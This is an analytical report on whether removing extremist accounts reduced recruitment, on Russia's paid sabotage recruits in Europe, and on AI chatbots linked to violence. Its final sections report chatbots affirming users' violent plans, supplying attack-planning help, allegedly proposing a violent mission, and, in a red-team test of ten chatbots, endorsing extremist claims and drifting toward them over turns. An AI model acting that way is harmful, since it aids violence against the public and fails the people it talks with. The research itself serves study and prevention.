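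## Did removing accounts and channels reduce recruitment?

If propaganda produces recruits, removing it should reduce their number. Platforms have removed it on a very large scale. Twitter alone claims to have suspended 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and December 2017. An elasticity expresses how strongly recruitment responds:

elasticity = percentage change in recruits ÷ percentage change in exposure

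Suppose ten million people see a group's propaganda and 100 of them join. Platforms then remove enough of it to halve the audience. If the yield stays at ten recruits per million viewers, 50 people join, and the elasticity (the percentage fall in recruits divided by the percentage fall in audience) is 1. If 85 people join, recruits have fallen by 15% and the elasticity is 0.3. If 100 people still join, the elasticity is zero.

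When removal affects all viewers equally, the elasticity should be close to the attributable share. If 30 of 100 recruits joined because of the propaganda, halving its audience prevents about 15 from joining. The previous section's range of 10% to 50% therefore implies an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.5. The elasticity would be lower if the viewers lost were mostly people who had never cared about the propaganda.

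### Islamic State's decline on Twitter

Twitter began suspending large numbers of IS supporters in September 2014, just as Berger and Morgan were starting their census. By January 2015 it had suspended only 3.4% of the 20,000 accounts they studied most closely, but the suspended accounts were unusually active. The last column of the table gives their share of the network's activity, calculated from the averages.

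| | Suspended | Not suspended | Suspended accounts' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 678 | 19,322 | 3.4% |
| Average followers | 1,995 | 969 | 7% |
| Average tweets per day | 46.6 | 14.5 | 10% |
| Average retweets received (latest 200 tweets) | 141.2 | 15.2 | 25% |

The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of lost reach. Tweets with IS's main hashtag, the group's name in Arabic, fell from at least 40,000 a day in September to under 5,000 on a typical day in February, and opponents of the group wrote many of the remaining tweets. More than 8% of supporters' activity went into promoting replacement accounts.

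Traffic on the hashtag fell by almost 90%, but this overstates the loss of readers, because a small core of very active users and some automated accounts had produced much of the earlier traffic. Travel to Syria and Iraq does not seem to have fallen as far. Worldwide counts of recruits for January and December 2015 imply roughly 850 arrivals a month, compared with about 2,000 at the 2014 peak. However, the January and December counts come from different researchers, who used different rules for whom to include.

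Later studies found much heavier losses. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, followed a list of English-language accounts that a supporter maintained in 2015. Twitter suspended about 1.8% of the list per day. At that rate, a fixed group would lose 42% of its accounts in a month. Four users who kept coming back under the same names rarely regained their earlier followings, even when Twitter left them alone for several days. This sample is very small, and Berger and Perez chose these users because Twitter had suspended them most often.

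By early 2017 the pro-IS network on Twitter had almost gone. In *Disrupting Daesh*, Conway, Khawaja and colleagues (2018) found 722 openly pro-IS accounts with at least one follower, and Twitter suspended 63% of them within months. More than a quarter lasted five days or less. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014. In *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated*, two of the researchers, Conway and Lakhani, say the true figure for suspensions was probably over 90%, because Twitter suspended many accounts before the team could record them.

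IS could still use Twitter for short bursts of publicity. On 3 April 2017, Conway and colleagues identified 153 accounts that were sharing links to that day's propaganda. Only 35% were still active at the end of the next day, but by then supporters had opened new accounts to share the next batch. About three-quarters of the accounts that Twitter suspended for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017 had not yet posted anything, so the number of suspensions exaggerates the effect on readers.

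### Telegram and the Europol action

Many supporters moved to Telegram, where IS had fewer readers but more control over who joined its channels. Telegram says it banned 106,573 IS channels and automated accounts between December 2016 and May 2018. We can't calculate what share that was without knowing how many existed. Conway and colleagues also report inconsistent figures. They give an average of 422 bans a day for January to May 2018, but describe May as the busiest month on record, with 9,810 bans, or 316 a day.

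In November 2019 Europol, the EU's police agency, worked with Telegram on a much larger removal of IS channels and accounts. Most of the fall in travel had already happened by then, so the removal cannot explain it. IS had lost the last of its territory eight months earlier, which left few people with anywhere to travel to.

### Did travel fall because of the removals?

Multiplying the number of accounts by the median number of followers gives a rough index of IS's reach on Twitter. The index fell by more than 99%, from about 8 million in late 2014 (46,000 × 177) to about 10,000 in early 2017 (722 × 14). The monthly flow of foreign recruits also fell by more than 99% between 2014 and 2020. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the elasticity of recruitment with respect to reach is about 1.

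Border controls, prosecutions and IS's loss of territory could have reduced travel even without suspensions, so a fall in travel doesn't show that suspensions reduced recruitment. The index also leaves out people who moved to Telegram.

Some of the causation probably ran the other way, from IS's decline to its reduced online presence. Alexander (2017), in *Digital Decay?*, analysed 845,646 tweets from 1,782 English-language accounts that supported IS. She attributes the accounts' decline partly to suspensions and partly to IS's decision to move to encrypted messaging. She also suggests that IS's official media output fell because of its military losses. Those losses would have left it with fewer people to make videos and fewer victories to publicise.

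Jihadist attacks in the West are a slightly better test because they depended less on travel and territory. Their monthly average fell by about 20% after May 2017. If exposure fell by 90%, the elasticity would be a little over 0.2, within the predicted range. But this estimate is also weak. Exposure probably fell by less than 90% because of Telegram, which would make the true elasticity higher, but better policing and the loss of the caliphate probably prevented some attacks, which would make it lower.

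Comparing jihadist groups could separate these influences, because Twitter treated the groups very differently. A later study by Conway's team found that Twitter suspended 94% of pro-IS accounts, but only 23% of those supporting Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a rival group in Syria, and 10% of those supporting the Taliban, according to a submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. *A Snapshot of the Syrian Jihadi Online Ecology* reports that the rival Syrian groups kept strong communities on Twitter in 2017 and 2018. If suspensions reduced recruitment, IS should have lost more recruits than its rivals, after allowing for their different fortunes in the war. The Twitter studies did not test this, because they counted accounts rather than recruits.

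### Hate groups on Facebook

The best evidence on far-right and other hate groups comes from a study done inside Facebook, *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023). It covers six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once, and follows 26,359 users who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. The removals happened on different dates, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare audiences whose organisation had already lost its core members with audiences whose organisation had not yet lost them.

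Before the removals, the average user saw 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards that fell by nearly half an item, or about 10%. Part of the fall came directly from deleting the leaders' posts, but users also saw less hateful content from other people. They posted slightly less of it themselves, though its share of their posts did not fall.

Casual and committed followers responded differently to the removals. Users who had seen little or nothing from the removed members saw and posted less hateful content. Those who had seen the most from them saw and posted more of it at first, but within two months they too were seeing and posting less than they would have without the removals.

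This is good evidence that removing leaders can reduce hateful content on Facebook. But Thomas and Wahedi both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and outsiders cannot check the data on individual users. Thomas and Wahedi also could not see what people did on other sites. They argue that the most committed followers would have immediately become less active on Facebook if they could easily have found the organisation elsewhere, but this is not a safe inference because people can use two platforms at once.

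### Where banned users went

A group that moves to a smaller platform usually loses most of its audience. Britain First, a British far-right group, had over 1.8 million Facebook followers when the company banned it in 2018. According to *Banned* (Mitts, 2021), the group moved to Telegram and Gab, a social network with very little moderation, but attracted far fewer followers there.

Mitts matched about 30,000 Gab users to Twitter accounts with the same names and recorded when Twitter suspended any of those accounts. Compared with users who kept their Twitter accounts, suspended users then posted more hate speech on Gab, much of it promoting white supremacy.

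The result shows that people suspended from Twitter can take their hate speech to Gab, but not necessarily that suspension made anyone more hateful. Someone who can no longer post on Twitter may post more on Gab. Mitts treats the exact timing of suspensions as arbitrary, but a person who was becoming angrier might both break Twitter's rules and write more hate speech on Gab. Everyone in the study already had a Gab account, so the study cannot show how many banned users would have given up instead of moving.

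Removing a whole platform can also have little overall effect. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, technology companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with the American right, and it stayed offline for over a month. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels that tracked the browsing of 112,705 Americans and found that Parler's users spent more time on similar sites instead. This increase almost exactly offset the fall on Parler, according to *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. Parler's users had already left the mainstream platforms or added an alternative, so they were probably more willing to move than Facebook's casual users.

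Twitter responded to the Capitol attack by suspending Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) tracked 1,778 accounts belonging to Americans who had answered a survey before the suspensions. The news these people shared at first became more partisan, by about the distance between The Washington Post and the more liberal HuffPost, then moved back towards the centre over the following year. Similar users on Reddit showed no such trend.

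Some of the later decline in partisan news sharing may have come from people leaving. By April 2022 a quarter of the accounts were inactive or gone, and conservatives were more likely to have left. Sharing partisan news is very different from political violence, so this study provides little evidence about the people who attacked the Capitol or might commit similar violence.

A group's followers may change little after it is banned. In August 2018 Twitter removed the accounts of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group known for street fighting. Zhong and Zhang, in *Subdued but Unbroken*, analysed 12 million tweets from about 9,000 of its followers. The group's hashtags became less common, but followers continued to share right-wing news sites at about the same rate. Hateful posts fell slightly, which could have been due to chance. The Proud Boys still took a leading part in the Capitol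 attack 29 months later, though the group might have been larger without the ban.

### A ban with a better comparison group

The European Union's ban on the Russian state media outlets RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik is a cleaner test of how removal affects people who keep their accounts. The ban took effect on 2 March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while the outlets remained available in many other countries. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025), in *Censorship in Democracy*, compared Twitter users inside and outside the EU, using 677,780 tweets from 146,633 people. Both groups were reacting to the same war, and their pro-Russian posting had followed similar trends before the ban.

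The ban reduced users' pro-Russian tweets per active day by 10.9%. Other prominent pro-Russian users did not post more to compensate. Their tweets covered fewer topics, and those topics overlapped less with the outlets' coverage that day. Caesmann and colleagues conclude that the outlets had been giving other users things to say.

The ban's effect was strongest among people directly connected to the banned outlets. On Facebook, however, the closest followers of the removed hate organisation members reacted against the removals at first. One possible reason is that RT's followers relied on it for material, while the members of a hate organisation also gave their followers a community to defend.

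Even this study is a limited guide to recruitment, because it measured what people posted and because RT and Sputnik were news outlets with large budgets, not groups looking for fighters. Still, banning the two main sources of a message reduced its repetition by about a tenth, which suggests that most of the people repeating it had other sources or already believed it.

### Does removal harden those who remain?

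Critics of deplatforming argue that it drives committed extremists into smaller groups where nobody disagrees with them. Berger and Morgan raised this concern in 2015, after finding that the supporters still on Twitter increasingly followed each other. Conway and colleagues report that some supporters treated suspension as a "badge of honor" and that repeated suspensions may have brought the remaining supporters closer together.

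A group can look more extreme after a removal, even if none of its members have changed, when casual members leave at a higher rate than core members. In 2022 a campaign by activists and technology companies disrupted Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people. About 87% of its casual users left, but half the core members stayed, according to HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities*. If the forum had started with 900 casual users and 100 core members, it would have ended with 117 and 50, and the core's share would have risen from 10% to about 30%.

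There is also some evidence of real hardening. Newcomers to Kiwi Farms became more abusive during their first few weeks, and the most committed Facebook users posted more hateful content, though the Facebook effect reversed within two months. According to Zhong and Zhang's review of earlier work, banned Twitter users who moved to Gettr, another alternative network, were less abusive there than they had been on Twitter. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that these banned users were also more likely to stay on Gettr than people who still had Twitter accounts.

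Hardening would have to be very strong to cancel out the benefit of removal. If a group loses 90% of its audience, the remaining 10% must produce recruits at ten times the old average rate to keep the total the same. Part of that increase would occur without any hardening, because the people who stay were already more likely to act. If every recruit came from a core that shrank by half, recruitment would fall by half, no matter how many casual readers also left. This is one reason to expect recruitment to fall by a smaller percentage than the audience, which means an elasticity below 1.

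### The missing count of recruits

Removing a group's accounts and channels reliably reduces its reach on the platform that removes them, and groups seldom recover their whole audience elsewhere. The evidence on attitudes is weaker and more mixed, because most studies infer attitudes from posts, and people may post less without changing their minds. There is almost no evidence on violence, since none of the studies of removed accounts counted recruits or attacks.

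The closest evidence comes from Germany, where a law passed in 2017 made large platforms remove illegal posts quickly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that the law reduced hateful posts online, and that there were fewer crimes against refugees afterwards in towns where the far right had more Facebook followers. This suggests that moderation can prevent some violence, but the law targeted individual posts, and most hate crimes don't require a recruiter.

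Researchers could test more directly whether suspensions reduced recruitment by comparing languages. Berger and Perez noticed that after the Paris attacks of November 2015, Twitter's suspensions were concentrated on French and Arabic accounts, while the English-language network shrank only somewhat. If suspensions prevented people from joining IS, departures from French-speaking countries should have fallen faster than those from English-speaking countries. Researchers would also have to allow for the stricter policing that France and Belgium introduced at the same time.

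Forecasters do not yet have a measured elasticity of recruitment with respect to audience size. The predicted range of 0.1 to 0.5 implies that cutting a recruiter's audience by 90% would prevent 9% to 45% of recruitment.

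## What changes when the recruiter pays for small tasks?

The people who travelled to join IS or attacked in its name risked their lives or their freedom for a cause. A recruiter who pays can ask for less, and can approach people who don't care about the cause. Russia has recruited this way since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In response to the invasion, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to local people instead. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but less than 10% since 2024.

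### One recruit who found four more

On 20 March 2024 three men and a driver went to an East London warehouse that handled goods for Ukraine, and two of the men set it on fire. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage but hurt nobody. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* of October 2025, the judge said that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation banned in Britain as a terrorist group, had commissioned the attack.

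A Telegram channel that acted as Wagner's mouthpiece had over 500,000 subscribers. In 2023 and 2024 it published at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to contact a particular account. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, was in touch with that account and one other. He offered the arson job to Jake Reeves, an online contact, who recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived nearby, and Ugnius Asmena.

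Wagner's recruiters therefore gained five operatives by finding one, or six counting the driver, whom the jury acquitted of knowing involvement. Most of the group joined through people they already knew, as many jihadists do. Earl also discussed possible jobs with at least three other people, but there is no evidence that any of them carried one out.

Only Earl knew before the fire that he was working for Russia. Reeves and Mensah found out later and were still willing to consider more work. By then Earl was planning to kidnap a Russian dissident and attack his businesses, but police arrested him three weeks after the fire.

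Earl's case is evidence of what human recruiters can do from a distance. Some press reports called Earl's handler a chatbot, but the judge described "profiles or handles", and Telegram uses the word "bot" for any account with some automated features, such as a menu of languages. Journalists who contacted the same account while posing as a job-seeker concluded that a real person was writing most of the messages, according to *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime.

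### Counting incidents and people

The most useful count of operatives comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people involved in them. Other counts of incidents are much higher, including the one in *Priming, Destabilizing, Coercing* (Broekaert, Lyubarsky and colleagues, 2026).

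| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | Sabotage and similar acts attributed to Russia, across Europe | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 |
| Broekaert and colleagues | "Hybrid" incidents in six countries | February 2022 to December 2025 | 255 |
| German authorities | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany alone | 2025 | 320 |
| Dragonfly | Incidents potentially linked to Russia, across Europe | Start of the war to August 2026 | over 800 |

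The highest count is a poor measure of recruitment because over a third of the incidents that Dragonfly recorded in 2026 involved stray military drones from the war, which require no recruits.

The lowest count is incomplete. ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report, in September 2025, listed 110 incidents. Five months later they added 41, of which 29 had happened during the period the first report covered, so that report had missed at least a fifth of the incidents from that period. Many cases become public only when an investigation ends.

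The chance of identifying the people involved also varies by country. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states, but 69 for 210 incidents in Germany, France and Britain combined. At the Baltic rate, those three countries would have made about 187 arrests. Part of the gap is due to the kinds of incident, since cases involving drones, ships or hacking have not led to arrests. Some authorities also pursue suspects more actively than others.

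Even the trend is uncertain. Dragonfly found 62% more incidents in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports a rise of only 16% in the 12 months to September, citing a paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). But the article's arson figures imply that total incidents fell from about 100, when seven arson attacks made up 7% of them, to about 88 in the latest year, when 14 made up 16%. The 16% rise must therefore come from a different set of incidents.

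### Why recruits divided by subscribers is not a yield

Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, told OCCRP that recruiting saboteurs through social media was "trash fishing", because so few attempts succeed. He added that it costs very little, which explains why a recruiter would accept a low success rate. Kannik did not give that rate, and it cannot be calculated from the published numbers. The table shows the results of an attempt to do so, which assumes that the EU and Britain have about 520 million inhabitants. It uses two figures for Telegram's users in the EU from *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Telegram reports the lower figure, and outside experts estimate the higher one.

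| People who acted | Divided by | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Earl alone | 500,000 channel subscribers | 2 |
| Earl and the four others convicted of the arson | 500,000 channel subscribers | 10 |
| All 172 identified perpetrators | 500,000 channel subscribers | 344 |
| All 172 | 41 million Telegram users in the EU (reported) | 4 |
| All 172 | 75 million Telegram users in the EU (estimated) | 2 |
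| All 172 | 520 million inhabitants of the EU and Britain | 0.3 |

The figure of 344 per million is meaningless as a yield because most of the 172 may never have seen the channel. It therefore can't be usefully compared with the yield for IS among Britons who saw part of a hostage video, which was one-fifth as large. ICCT found that recruits also came through friends, prisons, and acquaintances from before the war who now worked for Russian intelligence. About half did not live in the country they targeted. The advertisements also appeared on smaller channels, on Facebook and on a gaming platform, so the channel's subscribers were not the whole audience.

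Earl may not have come through the advertisements either. He first made contact with Wagner in June 2023, when he joined a Telegram group with 47 other members, and the judge did not say he had answered an advertisement. If that group is the denominator, the yield is one recruit out of 48 people, or about 21,000 per million.

Other errors make 344 too low. Many of the channel's subscribers probably lived in Russia and could not have carried out a job in Europe. If only a tenth lived in Europe, the ratio would be ten times as high. Including the people the police have not identified would raise it further.

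If a fifth of the 172 came through the channel, police have identified half of all such recruits, and a tenth of the subscribers lived in Europe, the yield is about 69 ÷ 50,000, or roughly 1,400 per million. If Earl was the channel's only recruit and all its subscribers are included, the yield is two per million. Nothing published rules out either figure. To narrow the range, researchers would need to know how many people in Europe saw the advertisements, how many replied and how many of those did a job. Some replies came from journalists, so the number of replies would overstate interest.

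The figure per inhabitant is safer to treat as a minimum, and it is surprisingly low. About eight people per million travelled from the EU to join IS or similar groups, roughly 25 times the rate of identified Russian recruits, even though IS asked far more of its recruits. But IS wanted everyone who would come, while Russia needed only enough people for the jobs it had in mind. The number of paid recruits depends partly on how many jobs the recruiter offers, so the 172 recruits do not show how many Europeans would have accepted one.

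### Motive

Money was the most important motive among the 172 people, according to ICCT. A former Polish intelligence officer quoted by RUSI estimated that financial gain is the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland, though this is one person's judgement. ICCT could establish a clear pro-Kremlin stance for only 26 people (15%), and most of them were also paid.

The true share of believers may be lower still. ICCT gives Earl's group as an example of believers, but the trial judge decided that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his expressions of support for Russia might have been role play. The other four did not know Russia was involved when they agreed to the arson.

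Paid and ideological recruits sometimes both come from criminal circles. Of the 172 people, 44 had criminal records. ICCT's *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, the first report on the dataset, notes that IS also recruited European criminals by offering them redemption, which Russia can do without. Iran seems to be doing something similar. RUSI's *The Proxy Problem* observes that people who act for hostile states often have no identifiable commitment to their sponsor's aims and may know nothing about the conflict behind the job.

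When the recruiter pays for small tasks, the attributable yield should be close to the observed yield, although some of the recruits might have committed other crimes instead. For IS, the attributable yield was probably no more than half of the observed yield, because many recruits were already looking for a way to fight. By contrast, Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena had no known reason to burn down that warehouse until someone offered them money.

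### Commitment and reliability

The sums were often small. Participants in RUSI's workshop described offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder, and said that recruiters often failed to pay what they had promised. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received 5,000 euros for the arson. Reeves said he had been expecting £8,000, but he learned that the work was not up to Wagner's standards and that he would get nothing. Mensah said he was offered £20,000, and the judge found no evidence that he received it.

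The five men received custodial terms of between seven and 17 years, though Earl's 17 years also covered the later plot and his drug dealing. Like many jihadists, they were locked up, but they had expected easy money. Someone who accepts a job because they underestimate the risk has not shown the commitment of someone who leaves for a war. Publicity about long sentences might therefore deter paid recruits more than believers, but nobody has measured this.

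Paid recruits may also cheat. Reeves told a probation officer that he discussed further attacks with Earl only to mislead him after losing his fee. The judge accepted that Reeves might have hoped to trick Earl into paying, but noted that he had also recruited Mensah for the second job. Earl exaggerated his contacts and experience to his handlers, who sometimes seemed to realise it. A recruiter who cannot meet the recruits has trouble telling which of them will act.

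Observers disagree about whether Russia expects to use these people more than once. Euronews (2025) reported that handlers discard them after a mission and rarely use them again. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Russian services hope low-level agents will progress to bigger jobs, and cites Earl as someone they used again.

The best evidence is a dataset compiled by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University. *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025) described 127 people. By May 2026 the dataset had grown to 145, and the article had been published under a new title, *Russia's low-level agents*. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) reports that more than a third of the 145 took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries. Most were not known to have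 worked more than once. The data could overstate the share who did, because someone who does several jobs gives investigators more chances to identify them, or understate it, because investigators do not find every job and an arrest can end someone's involvement early.

The perpetrators carried out 89 of the 110 incidents in ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report, and the authorities prevented the other 21, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. That is a completion rate of 81%, even though Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in 2024 that the criminals Russia hired were unreliable and that the authorities usually caught them. The rate was 12% for jihadists who had radicalised mostly online and 29% for those who had radicalised mostly offline. This comparison overstates the paid recruits' relative success, because security services often keep foiled plots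 secret and vandalism is much easier to complete than a terrorist attack.

Moore's remark and the high completion rate are compatible, since police can catch people after they have done the job. Such arrests matter little to a recruiter who wants only one fire, as long as none of them leads back to the recruiter. They would matter much more to a recruiter who needed the same people to keep working in secret for years.

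Recruits can also complete their jobs without achieving the sponsor's aims. IISS found that the sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

Remote recruitment still required an organisation. Schuurman found a strict hierarchy in which intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries. The officers' security lapses sometimes exposed their links to the people doing the jobs. RUSI's *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, a guest commentary from October 2026, argues that AI agents could make Russia's approach cheaper and more persistent.

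## What have AI systems done so far to draw people towards violence?

Governments, researchers and lawsuits have linked AI chatbots to at least 13 people who committed or planned violence, or pledged allegiance to a violent group, since 2021. Most seem to have had a violent plan or an extremist cause before AI became involved. The table groups them by what the AI reportedly did, counting a cell in New Delhi as one person.

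| What the AI reportedly did | Cases | People |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged beliefs or plans the user already had | Windsor Castle; two teenagers in Singapore; Tumbler Ridge, Canada | 4 |
| Supplied information or helped with planning | Las Vegas; Palm Springs, California; Pirkkala, Finland; Tira, Israel; New Delhi; Sydney; Montreal | 7 |
| Introduced the idea | Jonathan Gavalas | 1 |
| May have written messages for human recruiters | A teenager in Northumberland, England | 1 |

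### Encouraging a plan the user already had

In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, in revenge for a 1919 massacre by British-led troops in India. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reports that he had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a Replika companion chatbot, which he treated as a partner. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

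Researchers disagree about how much the chatbot mattered. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes how Chail's personal fantasy grew, with the chatbot's constant affirmation, into a belief that killing the Queen was moral, though it notes that the chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism. Kenneth Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, concludes in RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* that the chatbot reinforced extremist beliefs Chail already held.

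Yeo says the same of two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024. They had pledged allegiance to IS after long conversations with chatbots, but the chatbots were not the main source of their radicalisation. The public account of these cases comes from Singapore's security service, not from a trial.

More serious allegations concern Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where an attacker killed eight people on 10 February 2026, including five students at its secondary school. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT built a profile of the attacker over months, kept track of her grievances and responded with empathy, as a friend might. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, and that several employees wanted to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account instead, and she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive has apologised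 to the town, and the company says it would now refer such an account to the police. The apology and the policy change don't establish that ChatGPT made her more likely to attack.

Varga considers Tumbler Ridge the clearest example of a chatbot acting as an "environment" that shapes how a person thinks, rather than an instrument they use. The evidence for this is weak because it comes mainly from people who are suing the company. Varga also has a commercial interest in the argument, having founded a firm that developed software for monitoring conversations with AI.

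### Supplying information

A 16-year-old in Pirkkala used ChatGPT for six months to help plan an attack, then stabbed three classmates. Varga describes similar use by a soldier who set off a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas, a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, and a 16-year-old who tried to stab police officers in Tira. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

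Two newer cases also involve teenagers. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* reports that police in Montreal arrested one in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the suspect may have used AI to plan it. In November a Sydney court sentenced the other to a three-year community order for preparing a terrorist attack and for offences involving extremist material. He had just turned 14 when he committed the offences in 2024. He said he had used AI for his plans and had first seen extremist content on TikTok, according to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026).

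These cases provide little evidence about persuasion, because someone who asks for help with an attack is already considering one. Good information could still lead to more attacks by helping more plotters succeed. In a conversion yield, that would increase the share of committed people who act, without producing new recruits.

### Introducing the idea

A lawsuit against Google alleges that its Gemini chatbot sent a user, Jonathan Gavalas, on a mission. Dukić and colleagues cite the case as one in which a chatbot guided someone to consider causing mass casualties. They discuss it alongside cases of users becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot or losing touch with reality, which they say is still relatively rare.

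This allegation matters more than the others for a forecast of AI recruitment because the aim would have come from the software, whereas in the other cases the chatbot helped people with aims of their own. But the claim comes from a civil lawsuit. To test it, a court would need the full record of the conversations to see who first mentioned violence and whether Gavalas had set up the mission as a story. Even if it is true, a single case cannot show how often this happens. People who have lost touch with reality might also make poor operatives for a recruiter who needs careful work.

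### A bot that may have used AI

The case closest to deliberate recruitment with AI involves a boy from Northumberland. When he was 15, a Telegram bot sent him daily messages urging him to carry out an attack, according to *Teenager convicted of terror offences after being encouraged by Russian extremists* (Stevens, 2026). Prosecutors said Russian speakers had sent the messages and that AI might have generated them. Telegram's use of the word "bot" is not evidence of AI, as the Earl case showed.

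The jury convicted the boy of belonging to The Base, a banned group that encourages violence to start a race war, and of possessing and sharing terrorist documents. It could not agree whether he had been preparing an attack, and prosecutors did not seek a retrial. In March 2026 a judge sentenced him to three and a half years.

The bot's messages, whoever wrote them, were a small part of what he read. He had joined far-right groups on Telegram as early as 2023, and his activity escalated after he messaged The Base in August 2024, according to This is the Coast's *Schoolboy 'groomed' online by Russian after joining far-right group jailed*. A Russian user who claimed to lead the group also urged him to act. Police found 253,005 messages on his devices and learned that he belonged to 25 extreme right-wing chat groups, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Northumberland Teenager Jailed for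 Multiple Terrorism Offences*. If the bot sent one message a day from August until his arrest the following February, it sent about 200 messages, less than 0.1% of the total.

### Comparing the cases with the number of users

Dukić and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots, and the total is now probably over a billion. Thirteen people out of a billion is 0.013 per million, whereas about eight per million of the EU's inhabitants travelled to join IS or similar groups. The chatbot figure is not a conversion yield, because almost none of the billion users received a message encouraging violence.

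A deliberate recruiter could do much better than one in 77 million. Companies train most chatbots to refuse to help with violence, and in nearly all of these cases nobody was trying to recruit the user. A recruiter could look for promising people, contact them repeatedly and offer them money. The count of 13 is also incomplete, because it leaves out people whose paranoid beliefs a chatbot reinforced before they became violent for personal reasons, and because investigators may never see a suspect's chatbot conversations. Varga found that existing counterterrorism monitoring had missed the AI involvement in nearly every case he examined.

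A recruiter could also do worse. Some of the 13 would probably have acted without a chatbot, so the yield attributable to chatbots could be much lower than the ratio. Some violence among chatbot users is inevitable. At a rate of five homicides per 100,000 people a year, a billion people would commit about 50,000 a year, and many of the killers would have used a chatbot for something. Almost all of the 13 were also pursuing their own aims. A recruiter with different aims would have to change what people wanted or pay them, while avoiding detection by the companies whose services it used. The ratio therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on what deliberate recruitment could yield.

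### How chatbots respond to extremist views

Researchers can measure what chatbots write more easily than what users do afterwards. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Dukić and colleagues tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Analysts played three kinds of user: someone curious about extremist ideas, someone who already believed them, and someone who wanted to act on them. Two analysts held each conversation separately, for up to ten exchanges, producing 180 conversations and about 1,800 responses, which they scored from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

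| Chatbot | Type | Average score | Responses scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
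| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, gave high-risk answers 90% of the time. The nine mainstream chatbots gave 54 high-risk answers, about one in every 30 responses, and 33 of them came from the three companion chatbots in that group. High-risk answers more often endorsed conspiracy theories than called for violence. The mainstream chatbots were no more cautious with users who wanted to act than with users who were curious.

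Excluding Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 in the first exchange to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it adopted extremist claims it had rejected at the start. Claude's average did not change. The method may explain part of the overall rise, because analysts could press harder when a chatbot gave a harmful or inconsistent answer. That could also have widened the gaps between chatbots. But ten exchanges are very few compared with Chail's 5,000 messages, so the study could have missed larger changes.

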